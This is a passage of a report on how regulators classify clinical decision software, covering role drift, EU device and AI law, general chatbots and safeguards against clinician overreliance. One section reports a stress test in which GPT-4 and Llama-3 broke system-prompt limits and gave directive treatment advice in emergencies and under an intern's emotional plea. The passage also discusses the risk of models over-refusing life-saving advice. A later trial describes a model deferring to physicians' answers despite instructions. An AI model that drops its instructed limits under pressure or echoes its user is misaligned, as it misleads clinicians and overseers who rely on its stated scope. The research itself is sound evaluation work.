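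There is a reasonable case for the amendment, because under the current rule a simple self-management app may need the same kind of outside assessment as software that guides hospital treatment. But the amendment could also make the labeled role more important than it is now. At present, a maker who claims that its software only informs still has to defend that claim to a notified body. If the claim were enough to put a product in class I, nobody outside the company would have to check it before the product went on sale.

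The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a legislative proposal in March, and Osborne Clarke described the revisions as pending at the end of July. The existing Rule 11 applies unless the revisions are adopted.

### Misuse that a maker can predict

Actual use first matters in the maker's risk management. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behavior.

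Suppose the instructions for a sepsis flag tell clinicians to consider laboratory results as well, but busy clinicians treat patients on the flag alone. The maker has to address that risk whether a lawyer would call it misuse or a careless version of the intended use. Clinicians have followed wrong advice in so many experiments that a maker would struggle to argue that overreliance was unforeseeable.

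Annex I also requires the maker to try first to remove or reduce risks through safe design, then to add protective measures such as alarms, and only then to turn to warnings and training. This gives a maker reason to fix an alert that clinicians can accept with one click but reject only by filling in a form. Telling clinicians in the instructions to use their judgment would not be an adequate substitute if a better design were practical. In the US clearance process, by contrast, the FDA's special power over likely misuse leads only to a warning on the label.

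The maker's duties continue after sale. Article 83 requires a system for collecting and analyzing data on a device throughout its lifetime. Under Annex XIV, the maker's clinical follow-up plan must also aim to identify systematic misuse or off-label use, so that the maker can verify whether the intended purpose is correct.

Of all the provisions in the Medical Device Regulation, this one comes closest to a duty to look for role drift. A European maker has to search for growth in its software's role and compare it with the stated purpose, whereas a US maker that learns of such growth may continue under the same authorization if there is no other evidence of a new intended use.

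Suppose a maker discovers that half its customers treat patients based on the flag alone. It could redesign the alert, warn the hospitals, or seek approval for the larger role, with new evidence and perhaps a higher class. Under the regulation, a common practice does not automatically become the intended purpose, so if the maker warns the hospitals and they ignore the warning, the software stays in the same class.

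The search may also miss much if the maker has only its usage logs. To measure how much the software influences decisions, the maker would need a hospital's help with a comparison like the one at the Swedish ambulance centers.

### Can a hospital become the manufacturer?

Article 16 extends the maker's obligations to any "natural or legal person" who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in service, or who modifies such a device in a way that may affect its compliance with the rules. A hospital is a legal person, so it could in principle fall under either provision.

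A European hospital might buy a sepsis score with instructions for clinicians to consider it alongside their examination and laboratory results. The hospital might then adopt a protocol that requires nurses to start antibiotics whenever the score passes a threshold, before a doctor has seen the patient. Would the hospital have changed the score's intended purpose?

There are good arguments that the hospital has changed the software's purpose. Its protocol sets out what the software is for, just as instructions do, and contradicts the purpose the maker stated. Article 16 also covers devices already "put into service", meaning they have reached the final user ready for use. At that stage, the hospital is the party most likely to change the purpose. The maker's clinical evaluation does not cover the new role, so unless the hospital takes responsibility for the evidence, perhaps nobody will.

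The main counterargument comes from the definition in Article 2(12). If the intended purpose is what the maker states, a hospital's internal protocol can't change it. On this reading, Article 16 would still apply to a distributor that bought a wellness app and advertised it as a diagnostic tool. Article 1(15) also leaves national law on the organization and delivery of medical care unaffected, and a treatment protocol looks more like organizing care than manufacturing a device. Finally, the requirement that makers look for off-label use suggests that lawmakers expected such use, and they can hardly have meant every doctor who departs from the instructions to become a manufacturer.

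The Court of Justice did not answer this question in any of the three cases above. The wristband ruling gives slight support to the narrower reading, because what customers might later print on the bands did not affect their status. But that case concerned a product at the time of supply, and Sidley thinks it offers only limited guidance on later customization.

The answer may well depend on how far the protocol departs from the instructions. As with the US label, routinely ordering blood tests after a high score fits the stated purpose better than giving antibiotics on the score alone. It also seems relevant that the protocol is written and compulsory and applies to every patient, unlike one doctor's decision about one patient.

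A hospital that modifies a device could take on the maker's obligations even if the intended purpose has not changed. Choosing an alert threshold within the range the maker permits is ordinary use, but if the hospital's programmers connect the score to an automatic order for antibiotics, they may have modified the device.

Those obligations would be very hard for a hospital to meet. It would need a risk management system, a clinical evaluation and technical documentation for software that another company wrote, and that company might refuse to share its code or training data.

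Article 5(5) may exempt the hospital from most of the regulation. It covers devices that a health institution makes and uses only internally, though these must still meet the relevant safety requirements in Annex I. The hospital must have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its clinical use. It must also show that no equivalent product on the market could meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. That would be difficult if a competitor sold a sepsis score approved for starting treatment. It is also uncertain whether a hospital "manufactures" a device by writing a new protocol for one it bought.

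A strict reading of Article 16 could discourage hospitals that fear becoming manufacturers from writing protocols for the software's use, even though a written protocol can be inspected, criticized and improved. If doctors instead treat every patient with a high score out of habit, the software plays the same role, but no document shows that anyone changed its purpose.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates use more directly. The AI systems it classifies as high-risk include medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under the current Rule 11, most AI software that advises on diagnosis or treatment needs that assessment.

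Article 14 requires the provider, usually the maker, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and to disregard or override the output. Awareness offers limited protection, since even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice. The ability to override is more valuable, if the hospital's rules allow staff to use it.

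Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to "deployers", the organizations that use an AI system, and so covers hospitals. A deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, monitor how the system operates, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The duty to follow the instructions may be the most useful provision in EU law for dealing with role drift. If the instructions rule out treating patients on the score alone and a hospital's protocol requires it, the hospital is in breach. Nobody has to decide whether the intended purpose has changed or whether the hospital has become a manufacturer.

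The requirement of authority also matters for nurses in the position Melissa Beebe described, who need a physician's approval to override an alert. A European hospital with that rule could hardly name the nurse as the person overseeing the system. It would have to name the physician and make sure the physician was available in time.

But Article 26 still depends on how the maker words the instructions. If the maker writes only that the software "supports clinical decisions", a hospital can give it a very large role without clearly violating the instructions.

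Under Article 25, the AI Act's counterpart to Article 16, a hospital becomes the provider of a system that was not high-risk if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the system was already high-risk, as sepsis software normally would be, the hospital becomes the provider by making a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the AI system itself. A hospital that rewrites its protocol but leaves the software alone does not clearly meet either condition, even if the new protocol gives the software a much larger role.

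These provisions do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the start from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Act also lists high-risk uses separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and the new start date for those is December 2, 2027.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include the rules on automation bias, may never apply to medical devices in their current form. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) says the Commission's December 2025 proposal may release medical devices from them. The change to Rule 11 could by itself have a similar effect on some products. Software that moved to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would usually stop being high-risk under the AI Act. A maker that successfully claimed its product only informs could then avoid both the notified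 body's assessment and the rules on automation bias.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's device regulations also take the intended purpose from the maker's label, instructions and promotional material. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance from the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warns that an inadequately defined purpose may be a serious failure to meet key requirements, for example if users lack information they need to use the software safely. An ambiguous purpose also makes it harder to produce good clinical evidence, because it is unclear what the evidence has to show.

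A precise statement of intended purpose would help with role drift because a hospital could compare its practice with it. If the maker specifies that a doctor should examine the patient before anyone starts treatment, a protocol that omits the examination is easy to spot as a departure. But spotting a departure does not by itself lead to a review. According to NHS guidance, an approved body (the British equivalent of a notified body), if one is involved, must review changes to the maker's intended purpose statement. If only hospital practice changes, the approved body has no new statement to review.

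Australia exempts some decision support software from entry in its national register of medical products, which devices normally need before sale. To qualify, the software must serve only to provide or support recommendations to health professionals, and must not directly process images or signals from other medical devices. Its maker must also not intend it to replace a health professional's clinical judgment.

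As in the United States, that last condition concerns what the maker intends. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's regulator, judges this from the maker's labeling, instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a hospital told its staff to follow every recommendation, the recommendations would replace their judgment in practice, but the maker's intention would probably be unchanged, so the exemption would still apply.

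However, exempt software in Australia is still a medical device. It must meet the basic safety and performance requirements, and its supplier must report serious adverse events. US law does not require such reports for non-device CDS, so the Australian regulator has a better chance of learning that a hospital's reliance on exempt software has harmed someone.

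## What role does a general-purpose chatbot have when clinicians consult it?

Regulators in the United States, Europe, Britain and Australia start from the maker's account of what its software is for. This works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, whose language model generates text in reply to almost any request. The maker may give the chatbot no medical role and may tell users not to rely on it for medical advice. Doctors can still ask it about their patients, and its role then depends on what they ask.

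A chatbot may move from informing a clinical decision to driving it within five minutes. Suppose a doctor pastes in the notes on a patient with a fever and asks for a summary. The chatbot gathers the relevant information, which N12 counts as informing. The doctor then asks for possible causes, and listing them also fits "inform". Next, the doctor asks which cause is most likely and what to do first. The answer guides the next test or treatment, so the chatbot has reached the "drive" level, and it stays there when the doctor asks for an antibiotic dose.

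Nobody could write an accurate definition statement (N12's term for the maker's summary of intended use) for a chatbot, because one doctor may ask about a rash and another about a stroke. If the statement covered every possible question, the product would belong in the highest category even when a doctor only wanted a summary. But a statement limited to summaries would leave out much of what doctors want.

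Role drift doesn't fit well either, because it assumes a labeled role from which practice can depart. A chatbot whose terms of use disclaim medical advice has no labeled role in care, so any clinical use is outside those terms from the start.

A chatbot's summary can change treatment even when it recommends nothing. If it leaves out that the patient is on dialysis, the doctor may order a large volume of fluid that a complete summary would have ruled out.

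### What clinicians ask for

Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions* reports evidence that health care providers are increasingly adopting language models for clinical decisions. The scale is hard to measure because a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone without the hospital knowing. Most physicians in the Pakistani trial consulted ChatGPT when they had the option, which gives some idea of the demand.

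In interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described using language models to suggest diagnoses they had not considered. They also used the models for a second opinion, typically after forming their own view of the case. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Forming a judgment before consulting a chatbot is a sensible habit, but the interviews record only what trainees believe about themselves. The pathology specialists also made their own estimates first, and the AI's output still influenced them. A trainee who uses a chatbot for reassurance may also stop looking for other explanations once its answer matches their own.

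### Does a disclaimer keep a chatbot outside device law?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, explain that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers disclaim any intention to give medical advice. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that device law does apply to a model intended to influence clinical decisions. Whether device law applies to a language model therefore depends on intent, as it does for other software.

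The FDA's letter to WHOOP showed that a disclaimer can't outweigh a product's design, but the maker of a general chatbot has a better defense than WHOOP had. WHOOP's feature only estimated blood pressure, while the design of a chatbot that also writes cover letters and code doesn't reveal a medical purpose. That defense weakens if the company advertises the chatbot to doctors or builds a separate version for health. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, already includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care.

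If the company learned that thousands of doctors ask its chatbot for diagnoses, the FDA could also treat that knowledge as evidence of intent, although the agency would presumably want other evidence too. The 2021 proviso on off-label use would not protect a company that has never sought authorization for its chatbot.

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the article, said that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work.

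### Can an instruction hold a model to a limited role?

A company might try to sell a chatbot to clinicians as non-device CDS by instructing the model to stay within the four US criteria. Weissman and colleagues tested whether such an instruction works, using the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

Each model received a prompt that described it as a decision support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorization, and set two rules. The model could only support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, and its advice could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. According to the prompt, a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive would break the rules, especially in an urgent situation.

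The researchers then made three requests. The first was about preventive care, and the second was about one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, so each percentage below represents 25 responses. They also repeated the test with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance. The table shows how often the final response was "device-like", meaning that it gave the kind of specific direction the rules prohibited.

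| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules when nothing was urgent, although Llama-3 briefly displayed prohibited advice in four responses before replacing it with an apology. In emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules every time. The added examples made no overall difference in emergencies, and after the intern's plea Llama-3 broke the rules about twice as often with the examples as without them. Getting directive advice did not require a trick, since GPT-4 gave it more often in response to the plain request.

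GPT-4's suggestions for sepsis included intravenous antibiotics. GPT-4 reached the public without any device review, while the Bayesian Health flag, which names no treatment, needed FDA clearance.

Weissman and colleagues judged all of the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their list of selected recommendations, in which Llama-3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it could worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

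The study tested only two models, and not in a clinic. Both are now badly out of date, and no medical journal seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models, so the rates are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave. The FDA has since revised the guidance but still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, so the emergency responses would also fail today's criteria.

Directive output does not by itself make a chatbot a medical device, because the legal test is the maker's intent. Such output matters more for a company that claims its chatbot only supports clinicians' judgment, because the company would need evidence that the chatbot behaves that way.

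A model that always obeyed the restrictions could also endanger patients. Some of the prohibited advice was to give naloxone for an opioid overdose or epinephrine for anaphylaxis, which bystanders are supposed to do. If a model withheld that advice to protect its regulatory status, the patient could die. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorize "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to a specific medical condition, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to assess such a broad product's safety.

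### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. The agency also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal authority.

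The paper outlines a possible way to rate risk on two axes. One is the activity the software performs, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Mondaq (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

- Informational and non-directive, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Informational but action-directing, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
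- Action-taking under a health care professional's supervision.
- Action-taking and fully autonomous.

Taking action includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. Risk generally rises along both axes, so an autonomous function is not always the most dangerous. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, advice about whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

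The FDA is considering how to test these products in a way that resembles how doctors are assessed. Makers would first run structured tests on the finished product, not just the underlying model, and then confirm its performance under realistic clinical conditions. One proposed test would check whether a product stays within its scope, and it closely resembles the Weissman experiment. It would include emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift outside that scope, and refusing too often would also count as a failure.

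### How the activity axis compares with inform and drive

The table applies N12 and the FDA's activity axis to the patient with a fever. Neither the IMDRF nor the FDA has classified these exact examples, so the placements are open to argument.

| What the chatbot does | N12 level | Position on the activity axis |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the record | Inform | Non-directive |
| Lists possible causes | Inform | Non-directive |
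| Names sepsis as likeliest and recommends antibiotics now | Drive, or diagnose | Action-directing |
| Drafts an antibiotic order for the doctor to approve | Drive | Action-taking, supervised |
| Places the order itself | Treat | Action-taking, fully autonomous |

The schemes look similar, but they separate the lower levels differently. N12's "inform" depends on whether prompt action follows, while the FDA's "non-directive" depends on what the output contains. A message that reads "Sepsis Risk High" recommends nothing, so it could count as non-directive even if every nurse who sees it calls a physician at once. N12 also puts the prediction of disease risk under "drive", whereas the FDA uses a cardiovascular risk score as its example of non-directive information. (The sepsis flag is only an illustration here, since the discussion paper concerns generative AI.)

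At the upper end, N12 groups diagnosis with treatment, whether or not a doctor reviews the result. The FDA's axis instead separates software that acts under supervision from software that acts alone. In that respect, it is closer to the degrees of autonomy in N81, the IMDRF's 2025 supplement. But N81 has a single degree for output that a clinician merely considers, while the FDA splits it into non-directive and action-directing output.

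According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the FDA's paper avoids the term "software as a medical device" and mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. Arnold & Porter finds that the paper's approach and the FDA's existing policy on decision support both consider whether a user can evaluate an output independently, among other shared ideas, but do not match exactly. The discussion paper leaves the existing policy unchanged.

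### Does the axis measure wording, design or use?

The activity axis mainly measures a product's design, meaning what it produces and what it can do without a person, and gives little weight to wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". If a chatbot responds that a patient like this one "would normally receive 2 grams of ceftriaxone", it has told the doctor which antibiotic to order and how much, without explicitly recommending it.

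The FDA also considers whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an output less directive. Commentators disagree about how firm its answer is. Hall Render reports that such a disclaimer "may not" have that effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) agrees, and treats this point as one the FDA has already acknowledged. Mondaq describes the matter as still under consideration. The FDA's skepticism is right, because a person told to go to the emergency department now has received an instruction, even if a disclaimer follows it.

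But this skepticism applies only once a product counts as a device. The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. A disclaimer might therefore help keep a general chatbot off the axis, even if it does nothing to lower the position of a product already on it.

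The scheme gives less weight to actual use. Two hospitals could use the same software to draft orders, with doctors at one checking each draft and doctors at the other approving them unread. The software would be "supervised" at both, although at the second it would be close to autonomous. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. On this view, harm becomes more probable as oversight decreases. That is reasonable if overseers catch errors, but in many experiments clinicians missed them.

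Some of the FDA's other ideas take more account of users. The agency is considering whether products for patients pose greater risk, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. It raises a similar question about generalists who use a specialist's tool. It might also place measurements and laboratory results higher on the consequences axis, since users often can't check them. The FDA would assess how conversations realistically develop, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. According to Innolitics, the proposed communication tests would cover automation bias.

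These are still predictions about use, made before sale. One method of confirming performance, shadow deployment, runs the software in a live clinic but hides its output from those providing care. This can show how often the software is right, but not whether doctors would notice its errors.

Monitoring after sale could reveal more. The FDA suggests that independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. A chatbot's logs contain the doctor's questions as well as its answers, so they are more informative than a sepsis flag's log. If a maker sold a product for summarizing records and found that half the questions were about doses, it would know that the product's role had grown. It still wouldn't know whether the doctors followed the answers. The FDA also suggests monitoring for "drift", meaning a decline in the software's performance, which can happen without any change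 in its role.

The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, argues that the FDA has not given companies or reviewers a consistent way to place a product on either axis. It warns that makers would design around sharp boundaries instead of reducing risk. It also wants the consequences axis to reflect the actual path from an output to a clinical action, including who reviews the output and their qualifications. This would bring hospital routines into the assessment. However, the Chamber would judge each output in its "intended clinical context", which again depends on the maker's description.

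### Since the comment period closed

Comments were due by October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500. On November 3, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the agency as planning to develop policy on these devices. The software guidance that the FDA issued on October 20 concerns drug labeling and expressly does not address whether a product is a device (Pollard, Mikson and colleagues, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*). As of early December, the FDA does not appear to have issued guidance on generative AI devices.

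Congress has not filled the gap. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Bill Cassidy released on October 29. The draft would create a risk-based process for reviewing software devices, and Cassidy was accepting comments on it until December 1.

The FDA intends to go further. Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health center, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft it over the coming year. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later.

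In the meantime, the FDA may set its policy through decisions on individual products, as it did during that earlier wait. Few precedents exist so far. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, a system with a language model that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both statements may be correct. In a 2024 summary for its advisers, the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral, and Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

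Two products in development, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, would test the boundary more directly. Both draft chest X-ray findings for review by a radiologist, who remains in charge of the final report but would start from a finished draft instead of writing one from scratch. In 2026, the FDA gave both products a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but does not permit sale.

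## Which safeguards keep clinicians deciding for themselves?

Radiologists who start from a finished draft and nurses who see a sepsis flag are supposed to judge whether the software is right. Makers and regulators try to protect that judgment with explanations, lists of options, confidence signals, training and warnings, or by asking for the clinician's own opinion first. A good safeguard helps clinicians reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice. Nearly all tests of these safeguards so far have used written cases, stored images or simulated patients.

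### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to show clinicians why the software gave its advice so they can notice bad reasons. US law relies on this idea when it excludes decision support from device review partly because clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, according to the university's account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model used.

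Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a drop of 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which exposed the fault but did little to help clinicians discount the advice.

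A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician must work out what that means. That effort may be why the heatmap failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice was easier than solving the problem alone. A clinician who has to reread the X-ray to interpret a heatmap saves little work by checking.

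Clinicians may also not look at the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating mannequins for sepsis in a simulated ward. A screen showed drug doses that the physicians believed came from an AI, along with four kinds of explanation. The physicians' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Attention to the explanations did not clearly increase, although the study was too small to rule out an increase. Physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how much they looked at them.

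Some explanations do help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiography study in which explanations that pointed to image features made radiologists more accurate than explanations based on typical examples. They also made the radiologists more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions. With visual explanations added, their accuracy was 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

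Language models can explain their output in words, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five diagnoses ranked by likelihood. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own. The table gives ranges because the results varied with whether the explanation was right, and its figures for the list are for the top-ranked diagnosis.

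| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the figures don't strongly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The radiologists seem to have done better with the reasoning because they followed right advice more often, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three outputs were equally right or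 wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

The radiologists had no time limit. The step-by-step output averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis, so it would take longer to read on a busy shift.

### Lists of options

Radiologists shown a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed its first choice most of the time, even when that choice was wrong. This is surprising because a list is supposed to keep the clinician's mind open, which is partly why the FDA favored lists over single answers in its 2022 guidance on decision support.

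The first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, so the percentages are imprecise. They also count radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. Still, the gap between the list and the other outputs is large. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, which makes physicians less likely to think of one that is missing.

Removing the ranking from an AI's list of diagnoses might help clinicians decide for themselves, because they could no longer just accept the first item. But an unranked list would look just as complete, and it would withhold useful information. GPT-4's list included the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases and put it first in 65 percent, so the order was a good guide. Clinicians would probably also need more time to compare the options. No trial appears to have tested an unranked list with clinicians, so its effect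 on reliance is unknown.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that software help people weigh the options they are already considering instead of recommending one. This would leave more of the decision to the clinician, but the paper argues for the design without testing it.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows clinicians which outputs to check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of one such signal with 72 physicians, all previously trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them.

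Half of the physicians saw the advice alone. The rest also saw a "nudge", which consisted of a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green at 100 percent.

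Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This sizable benefit was roughly half as large as the harm from flawed advice in the same team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models.

The overall score combines cases with flawed advice and cases with correct advice, so it doesn't show whether the nudge made physicians reject good advice. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with flawed advice, physicians improved by about 15 points on those. They could also have improved by more and done worse on the cases with correct advice. Everyone had the same session of about 75 minutes, so the score also doesn't show how much time the nudge would add on a ward.

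Qazi and colleagues suggest that the nudge could preserve clinical judgment, but a physician who rejects advice because the light is red may be deferring to the light. The errors that people planted may also have been easy for the other models to spot. In ordinary use, ChatGPT would make its own mistakes, and models trained on similar material might share them. A wrong answer could then get a green light, and physicians would have even less reason to doubt it.

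In routine work, dispatchers at the Swedish ambulance centers largely ignored the color that showed how confident the software was. The color may have failed because it showed only the software's confidence in its own output, while the nudge added the outputs of other models. Red also meant high confidence in the Swedish system but low confidence in the nudge trial, which could confuse anyone who used both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Confidence signals and good explanations helped, but three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

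### Asking for the clinician's opinion first

Software can withhold its advice until the clinician has recorded a decision. The clinician then has to think about the patient first, and has an independent answer to compare with the advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having clinicians record their own assessment before seeing the AI's. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others had to record their own first. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their first answers, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a first answer did not lengthen the task.

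The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it lowered their accuracy. But those who saw its output immediately did only slightly better than those who formed their own opinion first, because they also accepted its errors. Forming an opinion first made radiologists more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Researchers call designs like this "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same designs made people less likely to follow correct advice. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric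 judgments about a patient's risk of violence.

Letting people ask for advice only when they want it doesn't solve the problem either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants comparing photographs of faces followed both right and wrong advice more often when they had requested it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Their overall accuracy did not improve.

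The largest comparison among physicians found no clear advantage in having them answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first using conventional resources, then gave their answers to the AI, which responded with its own analysis and a comparison of the two.

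Physicians scored an average of 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they went first, compared with 75 percent for their answers before they saw any AI output. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

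One reason may be that the AI deferred to the physicians, even though the researchers had told it to disregard their answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48 percent of the time when the physician went first and 3 percent when the AI went first. A maker could avoid the problem by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's opinion.

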